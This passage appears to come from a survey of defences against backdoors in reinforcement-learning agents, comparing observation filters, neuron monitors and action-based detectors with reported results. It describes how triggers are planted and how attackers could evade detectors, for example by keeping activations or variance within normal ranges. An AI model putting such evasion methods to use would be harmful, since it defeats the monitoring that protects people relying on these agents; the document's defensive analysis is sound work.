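The filter removed the white square, and the agent's score returned to its clean level or above. Vyas says in his thesis that this took about 21,000 samples, which fits the minimum of 20,000. The missing tile was still visible after filtering, and the agent's score did not recover at any sample size. Changing the number of dimensions made little difference either, apart from a slight improvement above 25,000.

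The likely reason is that bricks disappear in ordinary games, so the pixels that show them vary in the clean data. The safe subspace has to include that variation, or the agent could not see which bricks were left. The covariance matrix records how pixels vary together but not which complete arrangements are possible, so this kind of filter cannot remove every impossible gap without also removing genuine ones.

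Only the third assumption failed here. Unstable training was not the cause, since the policy's weights did not change during the test and the same filter worked on a backdoor that the same method planted with a different trigger.

Running the filter also took several days, longer than training the agent, and Vyas and colleagues conclude that it is too slow for real use. The projection matrix for Breakout has about 800 million entries, and a direct implementation multiplies each observation by the whole matrix. The filter would need much less computation for an agent that observes a few dozen sensor readings.

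### When part of the trigger gets through

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how the filter's success depends on the direction of the trigger. Their agents help to manage a mobile phone network. Each observation holds eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, over 20 time steps. That makes 160 numbers, and the filter keeps 20 directions. For a trigger Δ, they compute

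$$\eta=\frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{outside}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where Δ<sub>outside</sub> is the part of the trigger outside the safe subspace. In the example with two speed sensors, η is 1 for the first trigger, 0 for the second and about 0.71 for the third.

They first built triggers that lay entirely outside the safe subspace. The filter restored all the lost return for each of four attacks, which follows almost directly from how they built the triggers. They then let the attacker lower the data rates and raise the error rates directly, without requiring the trigger to stay outside the safe subspace. The table shows how much of the lost return came back. The last column covers an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Uddin and colleagues trained theirs only on clean data.

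| Attack | η | Projection | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection worked only when nearly all of the trigger lay outside the subspace. Against SleeperNets, it removed about two thirds of the trigger by this measure but restored less than a quarter of the lost return, so what remained was often enough to activate the backdoor.

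The autoencoder did far better because it can learn curved relationships between the measurements, whereas a projection can represent only flat ones. In the robot example, it could in principle learn both that the sensors agree and which speeds occur.

However, this test makes filtering look easier than it is. The agent has two actions, and one of them is harmful in every state. A filter that replaced every observation with the same average one would probably score well, even though it would remove all information about the current state. The triggers also resemble a real network fault, with low data rates and many errors, so a filter that makes those readings look normal may hide real faults from an agent that is supposed to respond to them. A test in which the right action depends on the observation would show how serious that problem is.

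Uddin and colleagues' system also reports a possible trigger when the discarded part of the observation is longer than in 99% of the clean samples. This worked almost perfectly for triggers outside the safe subspace, with ROC-AUC values between 0.98 and 1.00. For the three attacks that defeated the projection in the second test, the values were between 0.52 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. Some triggers made the discarded part shorter than usual, so those observations looked safer than clean ones.

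A threshold set at 99% also produces false alarms in about 1% of ordinary steps, or about 36 an hour for a controller that makes one decision per second.

The calibration samples have to be clean as well. When 10% of them contained the trigger, the projection's recovery against the second version of BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger's direction had become part of the safe subspace. Triggers that lay entirely outside the original subspace still caused no harm. But the filter in this test kept only 20 directions, while the Breakout filter keeps every direction with a variance above 10<sup>−10</sup>, so even one recorded trigger among 20,000 samples could let that trigger through.

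### Replacing the observation with a prediction

A filter can also use what happened a moment earlier. The defender trains a second network on clean play to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t)$$

When a trigger appears, the agent acts on the predicted state instead of the observed one. A slightly wrong prediction does no harm if the agent still chooses the right action, so the training also compares the actions the agent would take in the predicted and real states. In results the method's developers reported in 2023, the agent's total reward fell by only 1.41% under attack.

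Prediction could in principle handle the missing tile. If the wall was whole a moment ago and the ball was nowhere near it, the network should predict that the wall is still whole. A projection can't do this because it processes each observation separately.

But if the trigger stays on screen, the next observation contains it too, and a prediction based on that observation may also include it. The defender could instead base each prediction on the previous one, but small errors would then build up, and the agent would gradually lose track of the real ball.

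Environments that contain other agents are also harder to predict. If the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, those moves really happen, so a filter that removed them would hide the opponent's true position. The agent might then lose because it doesn't know where its opponent is.

### Triggers made from ordinary objects

The missing tile is an in-distribution trigger. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdoors in DRL* that these triggers are a more serious threat than patches, because an attacker can activate them without altering the data between the sensor and the network.

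They built such triggers in three environments. In Randomized LavaWorld, the agent crosses a grid with ten randomly placed lava squares, and the trigger is five of those squares forming a cross. In Colorful Memory, the agent must remember an object and find its match, and the trigger is a particular pattern of coloured wall squares. In a simulated driving task, the trigger is moving blocks in certain positions around the robot, for example one on each side.

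Backdoored agents selected for good performance in Randomized LavaWorld reached the goal in about 100% of clean episodes and did what the attacker wanted in 93% of triggered ones. The selected Colorful Memory agents scored 100% on both. However, these backdoors can be hard to plant. Most training runs in Randomized LavaWorld, across all the triggers and network designs, did not reach the required performance.

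Ashcraft and colleagues also found that backdoored agents in Colorful Memory often misbehaved when the walls merely resembled the trigger. To reduce this, they added training episodes with colour patterns that nearly matched the trigger and rewarded normal behaviour in them. An attacker who skipped this step would leave a backdoor that a defender might find by accident.

In-distribution triggers are rarer in some environments than in others. The main colour pattern in Colorful Memory uses nine squares with six possible colours each, so it appears by chance about once in ten million episodes. A cross of lava in Randomized LavaWorld is much more common, appearing in roughly one episode in 1,800. This estimate assumes that the outer ring of the 11-by-11 grid is wall, as is usual in MiniGrid, which leaves 79 squares where the ten random lava squares can fall. A defender who recorded 10,000 clean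 episodes would expect five or six to contain the trigger, although the agent might not see it every time.

### Watching the neurons instead of the screen

A trigger that looks ordinary still has to change what the policy does, so it must change the activity of some neurons. Vyas and colleagues used this idea to build a monitor. They tested it on a MiniGrid task in which the agent must pass through a gap in a river of lava to reach a green goal square. The grid also contains a row of three lava squares. When this row and the river form a cross, the backdoor makes the agent walk into the lava.

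One clean agent and one backdoored agent each trained with PPO for 60 million frames. On 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both reached the goal about 95% of the time. Vyas explains in his thesis that when the trigger was present in training, the backdoored agent received a reward of 1 for entering the lava and −1 for moving to the goal, the reverse of the normal rewards.

#### Testing for a difference

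First, they checked whether the trigger affects the neurons differently from another important sight, the goal. They recorded the 256 neurons of the actor network in 3,682 steps with the goal in view and 3,219 steps with the trigger in view. Then they compared the two groups, one neuron at a time, with a Mann–Whitney U test. This test takes every possible pair of one trigger step and one goal step, and counts how often the neuron is more active in the trigger step:

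$$\hat p=\frac{U}{n_1n_2}$$

*U* is that count, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If the trigger and the goal affect a neuron in the same way, *p̂* should be close to 0.5.

Many neurons differed significantly (*p* < 0.05), and some differed a lot. The significance test alone is weak. With samples this large, a neuron that was more active in just 51.4% of the pairs would pass, even if the steps were all independent. About 13 of 256 neurons would also pass by chance if the trigger affected none of them.

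A larger problem is that a cross of lava and a green square look different, so some neurons should distinguish them even in an agent without a backdoor. Repeating the comparison on the clean agent would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor. The detector provides more useful evidence because it has to separate triggered episodes from normal ones without prior examples of the trigger.

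#### The detector

The detector uses 64 neurons and needs no examples of the trigger. Vyas and colleagues recorded these neurons in 10,000 clean episodes, and set a normal range for each one by cutting off the lowest and highest values. They then counted how many activations fell outside the normal ranges:

$$C=\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{64}\mathbf{1}\big[h_i(s_t)<q_i^{\text{low}}\;\text{or}\;h_i(s_t)>q_i^{\text{high}}\big]$$

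Here *h<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)* is the activation of neuron *i* at step *t*, and the two *q* values are the ends of its normal range. The detector flags the episode if *C* exceeds a threshold. Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges, with the lower end at the 0.5th, 1st or 2nd percentile and the upper end at the 98th, 99th or 99.5th. They combined each with thresholds from 1 to 80.

The best version of the detector used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It detected 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. Vyas and colleagues give the highest ROC-AUC as 0.96 in their introduction and 0.98 in their detailed results. The detector only compares numbers the policy already computes, so it is fast enough to run at every step.

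By design, each neuron falls outside its range in about 4% of clean steps. With 64 neurons, that is about 2.6 unusual activations per step. According to the thesis, the 10,000 episodes contained about 50,000 steps, or five per episode, so an average clean episode would have about 13 unusual activations. If the count runs over a whole episode, as it does in the formula, a clean episode of 20 steps would have about 51. A threshold that suits short episodes would then flag long clean ones, but dividing the count by the number of steps would fix this.

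The reported F1 score is about what equal numbers of clean and triggered episodes would produce. Triggers should be much rarer in use. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the detector will produce about 30 false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only slows a robot down for a moment, but it would be a serious problem if each alarm handed control of a car to a human driver.

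A detector can flag an episode correctly but too late, after the agent has entered the lava. To prevent harm, it has to reach the threshold before the agent takes the dangerous action, and the 92% figure doesn't show how often that happens.

### Neural Watchdog

In his thesis, Vyas develops this detector under the name Neural Watchdog, which is also the name of an open-source tool. He argues that monitoring an agent is harder than monitoring a classifier because an agent's neuron activity changes during an episode as it gets closer to its goal. The detector therefore has to distinguish unusual activity from these normal changes.

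The thesis reports the same main results as the earlier paper and lists testing in only one MiniGrid environment as a limitation. Vyas notes that the experiments covered more than ten arrangements of the trigger, which makes the test more varied, but every arrangement was still a cross of lava shown to the same kind of agent.

The thesis's Atari experiments test new attacks and how well BIRD and SHINE resist them. They don't show how well Neural Watchdog would work on Atari games, where episodes last thousands of steps and the policy needs a much larger network to process the screen.

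An attacker who knows about the detector may also be able to avoid it. The threat model gives the attacker full control of training, so they could penalise activations outside the clean range while planting the backdoor. The trigger would then have to work through combinations of individually normal activations. Neural Watchdog checks each neuron separately, so it could miss a combination that never occurs in clean play, just as the projection failed to catch the missing tile.

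### A fixed policy in a changing environment

Unlike activation clustering, Neural Watchdog does not need the poisoned training data. It monitors a finished policy with fixed weights, so drift during training no longer matters. In a network without memory, the same observation then always produces the same activations. If the agent continues learning, each update changes the network slightly, and the defender has to record new activation ranges.

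Changes in the environment can cause false alarms even if the policy never changes. If the owner of a delivery robot recorded its normal neuron activity in summer, the robot may produce unusual activations when it first drives through snow. The detector cannot distinguish these from activations caused by a trigger. A filter could remove the snow from the observation, and the robot would then drive as if the road were dry.

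Rare but legitimate situations cause a similar problem even when the environment stays the same, because some will be missing from the clean samples. If a situation arises in one episode in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded episodes contain no example of it.

Recording more episodes helps with this, but the detector will still flag rare situations, even ones the defender has recorded. For example, the neuron that fires when the walking robot stumbles is active in only 0.1% of steps, and the detector ignores the top 2% when it sets the normal range. The neuron's upper limit is therefore zero, however long the defender records, and every stumble pushes the neuron above it. One neuron would not set off the alarm, but a stumble probably affects many, and the alarm would then go off when the robot most needs its own policy to regain its balance.

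The defender could put the robot in awkward positions and record separate ranges for them, but this requires knowing in advance which rare situations matter. The defender could instead use the lowest and highest recorded values as the limits, so that no recorded situation counts as unusual. But then a single trigger in the clean data could widen the ranges enough to hide the backdoor, and in Randomized LavaWorld, 10,000 clean episodes would probably contain several triggers.

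## Monitoring actions and planning ahead during use

Besides filtering observations or monitoring neurons, a defender can watch the agent's actions, as three defences from 2026 do. BehaviorGuard compares the agent's action probabilities with those from normal play. Plan2Cleanse searches a simulator for moves that make the agent fail, then plans around them during use. PolicyGuard checks each pair of observation and action as it occurs.

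| Defence | What it reads from the agent | What else it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Clean runs | Raises an alarm and replaces actions |
| Plan2Cleanse | Observations, actions and rewards | A simulator | Finds triggers and replaces actions |
| PolicyGuard | Observations and actions | 20,000 clean episodes and their final rewards | Raises an alarm |

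### Scoring the drift in action probabilities

To set up BehaviorGuard, the defender collects runs without the trigger and records the probability of every action at every step. This gives a mean μ<sub>k</sub> and a standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> for each action *k*. During use, the method takes the current probabilities *p<sub>t,k</sub>* and computes what Yu and colleagues call the behavioural drift score:

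$$\text{BDS}_t=\frac{d_{t,1}^2+d_{t,2}^2+\dots+d_{t,K}^2}{2},\qquad d_{t,k}=(p_{t,k}-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$$

Here *d<sub>t,k</sub>* is how many standard deviations the probability of action *k* lies from its mean, and *K* is the number of actions. In clean play each squared term averages 1, so the score averages *K*/2 no matter how much the agent's behaviour varies.

Suppose an agent has three actions with mean probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a trigger changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the new values lie 5, 2 and 14 standard deviations from their means. The score is (25 + 4 + 196)/2 = 112.5, compared with a clean average of 1.5. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for every action, the same change scores only about 4.3. A clean step in which the agent was certain of the third action would score 7, so the triggered step would look more normal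 than the clean one.

Because the means and standard deviations cover every situation in the clean runs, they describe how much the agent favours each action overall but give little indication of what it should do on the current screen. In an extreme case, an agent is always certain of its move and uses four actions equally often. Each standard deviation is then 0.43, and every clean step scores exactly 2. A targeted backdoor that makes the agent certain of the attacker's action also scores 2. An untargeted one that makes all four actions equally likely scores 0, the lowest possible value.

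Real policies are less extreme. Yu and colleagues report ROC-AUC values above 0.90 on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, so the method does detect backdoors in these games. A more direct solution would be to judge each action in its context. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) does this for robot swarms, using a network that estimates how likely an action is given the robot's position and the robots around it.

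### From single steps to a whole run

BehaviorGuard also looks at how the drift scores are distributed over a run. It places a small bell curve *G* of width *h* on each of the *N* scores *b<sub>i</sub>* and adds the curves up, which gives an estimate of how common each score is. The tail statistic is the share of the run's *T* steps whose scores are rare:

$$\hat f(b)=\frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G\!\left(\frac{b-b_i}{h}\right),\qquad \text{tail}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(\text{BDS}_t)<\tau_{\text{tail}}\big]$$

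The cut-off τ<sub>tail</sub> is the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs, so about 5% of clean steps count as rare. An unusually low score can be as rare as an unusually high one.

The method then expresses the run's average drift and its tail statistic as numbers of standard deviations above their clean averages, and combines them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{z_{\text{BDS}}+z_{\text{tail}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

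For example, suppose clean runs have an average drift of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a tail of 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A run with an average drift of 1.9 and a tail of 9% has *z* values of 2 and 4, which gives a score of about 4.2. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of clean runs' scores, so about one clean run in 20 also sets off the alarm. If those scores followed a standard bell curve, the threshold would be about 1.6.

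### When a backdoor makes behaviour more uniform

The threshold relies on backdoors raising the drift score, but Yu and colleagues found that their effect depends on the environment. In Breakout, the scores of a clean policy were tightly concentrated, and backdoors spread them out. In Sumo, a clean policy's scores were already widely spread because it had to react to its opponent. The *BACKDOORL* attack narrowed the distribution by making the victim follow a fixed losing strategy.

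A narrower distribution can lower the tail statistic. BehaviorGuard's published algorithm estimates the density from the run under test and takes only the cut-off from clean runs. If the scores followed a bell curve, doubling their spread would raise the tail statistic from 5% to about 12%, while halving the spread would lower it to about 2%. A rule that flags only high values would catch the wider spread but count the narrower one as unusually good behaviour.

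A defender could flag unusual values in both directions, but would then need stricter cut-offs to keep the same number of false alarms. The range of normal behaviour also depends on the opponents. If that range was calibrated against a predictable opponent, the agent might look suspicious when it faces a more inventive one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require recalibration.

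For competitive games, the method adds a third measurement, the density change rate, which is the average change in the estimated density from one step to the next. A victim that suddenly switches strategy should cause an abrupt change in this density even if its drift scores stay in the normal range. The test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game. Each table cell gives the ROC-AUC, followed by the share of triggered episodes detected when 1% of clean ones set off an alarm.

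| Game | Drift and tail | Change rate only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 / 52% | 0.93 / 78% | 0.98 / 92% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 0.80 / 45% | 0.90 / 72% | 0.96 / 88% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 0.82 / 50% | 0.92 / 75% | 0.97 / 90% |

The drift and tail measurements miss about half of the triggered episodes, and the change rate alone does better than the two combined. In contests, the timing of a change in behaviour seems more informative than its size.

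It is unclear how the method obtained these scores, because the formula requires a separate probability for each action and the simulated bodies have continuous actions. Yu and colleagues list continuous-action policies as future work but describe these contests as having continuous actions.

### Where the clean statistics come from

Yu and colleagues say that clean behaviour can be estimated from a limited number of test runs or historical logs, but the estimate depends on whose runs are used.

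If the defender builds the baseline from the suspect agent's own behaviour, it already includes any permanent bias the backdoor introduced. The defender can still detect when a trigger changes the agent's behaviour, but cannot use the baseline to show that the agent was backdoored before the trigger appeared. This weakens the claim that backdoors leave detectable traces even without a trigger, since finding those traces requires a comparison with a clean policy.

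A clean agent from another source creates a different problem, because two equally good agents can favour different actions. Suppose the reference agent has mean probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the suspect agent has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1 for all three actions in both agents. Even without a backdoor, the suspect agent's drift score would average 10.5, seven times the reference agent's average. The defender could reduce the risk of a false alarm by using several clean agents, but the variation among them would widen the normal range and hide weaker backdoors.

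### Replacing actions from a timetable

When BehaviorGuard detects a backdoor, it can also override the agent. It marks a step as suspicious if the drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on clean steps. After five suspicious steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action with a reference action half the time until the suspicious steps stop.

If clean steps were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur about once in three million steps. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so false alarms probably cluster, and the true rate could be far higher. The delay also always lets the first four harmful actions through, along with about half of the later ones.

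For each time step of an episode, the defender records the most common action at that step in clean runs as the reference action, and the list repeats when it runs out. But at step 300 of Breakout, the ball may be on the left in one game and on the right in another, so replacing the agent's action with the reference action could move the paddle away from the ball.

Even so, the reported results are very good. The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the rest, with SHINE for comparison.

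| Task | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, SHINE | No trigger, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33 | 518 | 571 | 445 |
| Space Invaders | 114 | 783 | 952 | 722 |
| Seaquest | 141 | 1,656 | not tested | 1,663 |
| Pong | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 18.3% | 47.8% | 47.2% | 48.7% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 15.9% | 36.6% | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 18.8% | 49.7% | 45.2% | 49.9% |
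| Team trained with QMIX | 21.9% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Team trained with COMA | 35.7% | 94.2% | 88.1% | 95.1% |

Without the trigger, BehaviorGuard never reduced performance by more than about 1%.

The timetable works surprisingly well. In Breakout, the protected agent scored higher with the trigger present than the unprotected agent did without it. Yu and colleagues attribute such over-recovery to regularisation effects. Alternatively, the test games may all begin in much the same way, making the timetable close to a recording of a good game. Testing with random starting positions or randomly chosen replacement actions would help distinguish between these explanations.

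BehaviorGuard's advantage is clearer against less familiar attacks. Yu and colleagues measure the share of lost performance that each defence restores, where 1 means a full recovery. Against a backdoor planted with rewards in the normal range, BehaviorGuard scored 1.09, SHINE 0.72 and BIRD 0.64. In another test, a patch moved through the four corners of the screen in four consecutive steps, and the harmful actions began only afterwards. BehaviorGuard scored 0.98, SHINE 0.88 and BIRD 0.74. These results fit BehaviorGuard's design, which does not involve reconstructing a trigger.

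It was less consistent against untargeted backdoors than against targeted ones. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small.

The defence adds little running time. Calibration on 1,000 episodes took 19 minutes, and the next 1,000 episodes took 16.2 minutes, compared with 13.8 minutes without a defence. In the same comparison, BIRD needed 1.3 hours in total, the projection filter of Bharti and colleagues 2.2 hours, and SHINE 6.75 hours.

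### Searching for moves that make the agent fail

BehaviorGuard waits for the agent to behave strangely. Plan2Cleanse looks for triggers in advance, by playing against the suspect agent in a simulator. Chen and colleagues (the developers of Plan2Cleanse, not of BIRD) use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each node is a state of the game and each branch is a possible move by the opponent:

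1. Start from a chosen state and follow promising moves down the tree.
2. Add a new move for the opponent.
3. Let the suspect agent respond, and continue the simulated game to a fixed depth, for example 10 steps for humanoids or 60 for ants.
4. Add up the reward that the suspect agent lost, and credit it to the moves that led there.

After many repetitions, the defender replays the most harmful sequences to check that they reliably make the agent fail.

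The moves of a simulated body are continuous, so the search can't try them all. With a fixed probability, it picks a move at random from the whole range. Otherwise, it picks one from the region around the most damaging move so far, which contains every move closer to that one than to any other already tried. Suppose a move is a single number between 0 and 1, the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 did the most damage. The region around 0.5 runs from 0.35 to 0.7. If the search then tries 0.6 and it does even more damage, the new region runs from 0.55 to 0.75.

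To credit a move *a* in state *s*, the search uses the best continuation it has found:

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow r^{(-)}+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

Here *r*<sup>(−)</sup> is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. Many tree searches average over all continuations instead of taking the maximum, which would work badly for this task. If one continuation out of 100 completes the trigger and loses the agent 100 points, and the others lose nothing, the average loss is only 1 point but the maximum is 100. The maximum also counts in full a large loss that happened by chance, which is why the replay check matters.

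Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in ten agents for each contest and for the simulated wireless network. In the network, the suspect agent assigns phones to base stations, and the attacker controls one phone. A sequence of signals from that phone counts as a trigger if it disconnects another phone that had a stable signal. The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found a trigger.

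| Setting | Random moves | *PolicyCleanse* | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse has the largest advantage when the backdoor rarely responds to its trigger, although it still misses about a quarter of those cases. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search with different random seeds. If the searches failed independently, three of them would miss only about 2% of those cases. But the failures may well be concentrated in a few difficult agents, in which case repeating the search would help much less.

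The method found no triggers in clean agents and produced no false positives in 100,000 episodes in which Chen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. This is the best false-alarm record of the three defences, partly because the method defines failure strictly. A humanoid, for example, has to fall over, so a backdoor that only made it run slowly would not count unless the defender changed the rule.

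The reported search lengths are harder to interpret. Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 environment steps to find a trigger for a humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. With sequences of ten moves, 46 steps allow fewer than five attempts. That seems too few to guide a search when random moves almost never succeed, so the figure may leave out some of the simulated play.

### Planning around a trigger

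During use, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's latest move falls in a region that the search marked as dangerous. If it does, the method plans the agent's next action instead of using the policy's action. It simulates several hundred short futures, adding slight random noise to the policy's actions in the first few steps, and chooses the initial action that leads to the highest return. The dangerous regions include states shortly before the failure, so planning can start before the trigger is complete.

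This requires more of the simulator than the earlier search did. The simulator has to start from the current state of the real game, predict how the opponent will continue and finish before the agent needs to act. Chen and colleagues argue that moderate errors are tolerable because each plan covers only a few steps. The short horizon is also a weakness, since some backdoors take dozens of steps to do their damage. The simulated agent also follows the backdoored policy, with only a little noise added at first. That noise may not be enough to find the right action if it is far from the backdoored one.

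Plan2Cleanse had mixed results in the contests. With the trigger present, it raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for *PolicyCleanse* and 47.0% for a clean agent. The protected agent won more often than the clean one, so planning must have done more than cancel the backdoor. Giving the clean agent the same planner would show how much of the gain came from planning alone. For ants, Plan2Cleanse reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for *PolicyCleanse*. In the wireless network, the average data rate returned to at least 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the 12.1 of a clean controller.

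Planning each action in the network took about 26 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues say this is well within the 10 milliseconds to one second that such a controller has, but it would be too slow at the strict end of that range. Planning takes about 50 simulated steps per action in the network and 2,000 for the humanoids, so if each step took the same time, a humanoid would wait about a second for each action.

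#### Finding a patch on the screen

On Atari games, the trigger is a patch on the screen rather than a sequence of moves, so Plan2Cleanse uses a simpler procedure. It divides the screen into a seven-by-seven grid, paints over one cell at a time, and checks whether the agent's action changes. If painting over exactly one of the 49 cells changes the action, that cell gets a vote. The cell with the most votes probably contains the trigger.

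The procedure can find a patch only if the patch appears in the frames. In one test on backdoored agents, it appeared in 10% of 1,000 frames. For a square trigger, only 15 frames produced a vote, and 14 of those votes went to the right cell. With the same patch on screen, a clean agent produced 18 votes, nine of them for a single cell. Chen and colleagues take this to show no consistent trigger, because the cell received votes in fewer than 1% of all frames. By that measure, the real trigger scored 1.4%, narrowly above the false one's 0.9%. Their written rule requires only that one cell get more votes than any other, so the clean agent could well have been flagged as backdoored.

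After locating the trigger, the planner brought the agents' scores close to those of clean play, with 0.95 in Pong and 20.5 in Breakout. Larger patches were harder to counter. In separate Pong tests, the score fell from 0.99 with a three-by-three square to 0.75 with a five-by-five one. The method suits triggers that fit inside one cell. If a trigger has several objects in different parts of the screen, painting over any one of them might stop it, and the frame would then produce no vote.

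Comparisons between these defences need some caution. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce Yuan and colleagues' reported results for SHINE, even after using the official code and exchanging emails with its first author, and left the method out of their tests. Yu and colleagues, however, found SHINE to be one of the strongest methods.

### Judging a step before the episode ends

Some defences need a complete episode to identify suspicious steps, by which time an agent driving a car may already have crashed. *PolicyGuard* estimates how unfamiliar each step is as soon as it happens, using only the agent's observations and actions.

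The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. The variance is small near the model's training data and grows with distance from it. The defender first records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in a clean environment. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, turns each step and its history into a list of numbers *h*. The Gaussian process learns to predict an episode's final reward from these lists. The defender uses only the variance of the predicted reward.

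Similarity between two steps falls with the distance between their lists:

$$k(h,h')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ sets the scale. With a single reference step *z* whose value is known exactly, the variance at *h* would be 1 − *k*(*h*, *z*)². A step at a distance of half of ℓ has a variance of 0.22, and one at three times ℓ has a variance of almost 1. The real model uses many reference points and allows for uncertainty in their values.

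This model also needs a summary of the whole episode, which doesn't exist yet while the agent is playing. *PolicyGuard* fills the gap with pseudo-trajectories. At step *t*, it takes everything that has happened so far and adds the remaining steps from a recorded clean episode:

$$\tilde X^{(i)}=\{x_1,\dots,x_t,\;\tilde x^{(i)}_{t+1},\dots,\tilde x^{(i)}_T\}$$

Here *x* is an observation with its action, and the tilde marks the borrowed steps from recorded episode *i*. The method repeats this with many recorded episodes, calculates the variance at step *t* each time, and averages the middle half of the results. If eight variances are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30, the average of the middle four is 0.04, which excludes the 0.30 from one badly matched ending. The method performed best with more than 64 pseudo-trajectories.

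The ball in Breakout may jump across the screen where the two parts meet. This may not matter much, because clean and triggered steps get the same kind of artificial ending.

*PolicyGuard* includes a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. The proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from the reference points, which is most of what needs to be shown. It also infers that lower similarity to every reference point always means higher variance, which does not follow when the reference points resemble one another. The experiments are better evidence, and the table gives their average ROC-AUC for single steps in three Atari games with patch triggers and in four contests.

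| Attack | Method | Atari games | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | STRIP | 0.900 | not applicable |
| Learned | SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 |
| Learned | PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Hard-coded | STRIP | 0.482 | not applicable |
| Hard-coded | SHINE | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| Hard-coded | PolicyGuard | 0.868 | 0.878 |

In a hard-coded attack, the attacker supplies a normal policy, a failing policy and a rule that switches between them when the trigger appears. A customer who sees only the actions would not notice the switch. STRIP, the best method against learned backdoors in the Atari games, did no better than guessing against this attack. PolicyGuard was unaffected because it analyses only the resulting behaviour.

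The test used only the first four steps after each trigger. According to *PolicyGuard*, backdoored agents usually need at least seven harmful steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the contests, so an alarm within four steps leaves time to intervene. But the method does not include an intervention. It could switch the agent to a safe default action, but it is not obvious what that action would be for a humanoid in mid-stride.

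Attackers who knew about the detector struggled to avoid it. In two contests, they chose harmful actions whose variance matched that of normal play. The agent did not learn the backdoor until the poisoning rate exceeded 40%, and by then its normal performance had dropped and its variance had risen. In Breakout, the detector still achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.837 against a trigger optimised to keep the variance low. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of games.

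### How many alarms a defender would get

False alarms are PolicyGuard's main weakness. Against the Rathbun et al. attack that uses ordinary rewards, it detected about 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. If one step in 1,000 contained a trigger, PolicyGuard would raise more than 100 false alarms for each correct one. Waiting for several alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, would reduce false alarms but leave less time to intervene.

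A defender could instead set the threshold for whole runs. *TMT* (2026) does this for robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. It records the highest suspicion score in each clean run, takes the 99th percentile of those scores and adds a margin. If a run has 200 independent steps, a false-alarm rate of 1% per run allows about one false alarm in 20,000 steps, compared with one in 20 for a 95th-percentile threshold on single steps.

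A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many triggered runs if its threshold is strict. In one *TMT* experiment, where a physical object made the robot pursue the attacker's goal, STRIP had an ROC-AUC of 0.94 but detected only 4% of the triggered runs at its calibrated threshold. Against another attack, the scores from *TMT*'s own detector separated clean and triggered runs almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC of 1.000 to three decimals, but the detector still missed about a quarter of the triggered runs. Its threshold came from clean runs on other tasks, so it was too high for the new ones.

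A threshold can also be too low for new tasks. In the physical-object experiment, an anomaly detector called RND wrongly flagged 3.4% of clean runs when it had clean recordings from all the tasks, but 37.4% of clean runs on the remaining tasks when it had recordings from only three. The false-alarm rate of *TMT*'s detector rose from 0.6% to 8.6%.
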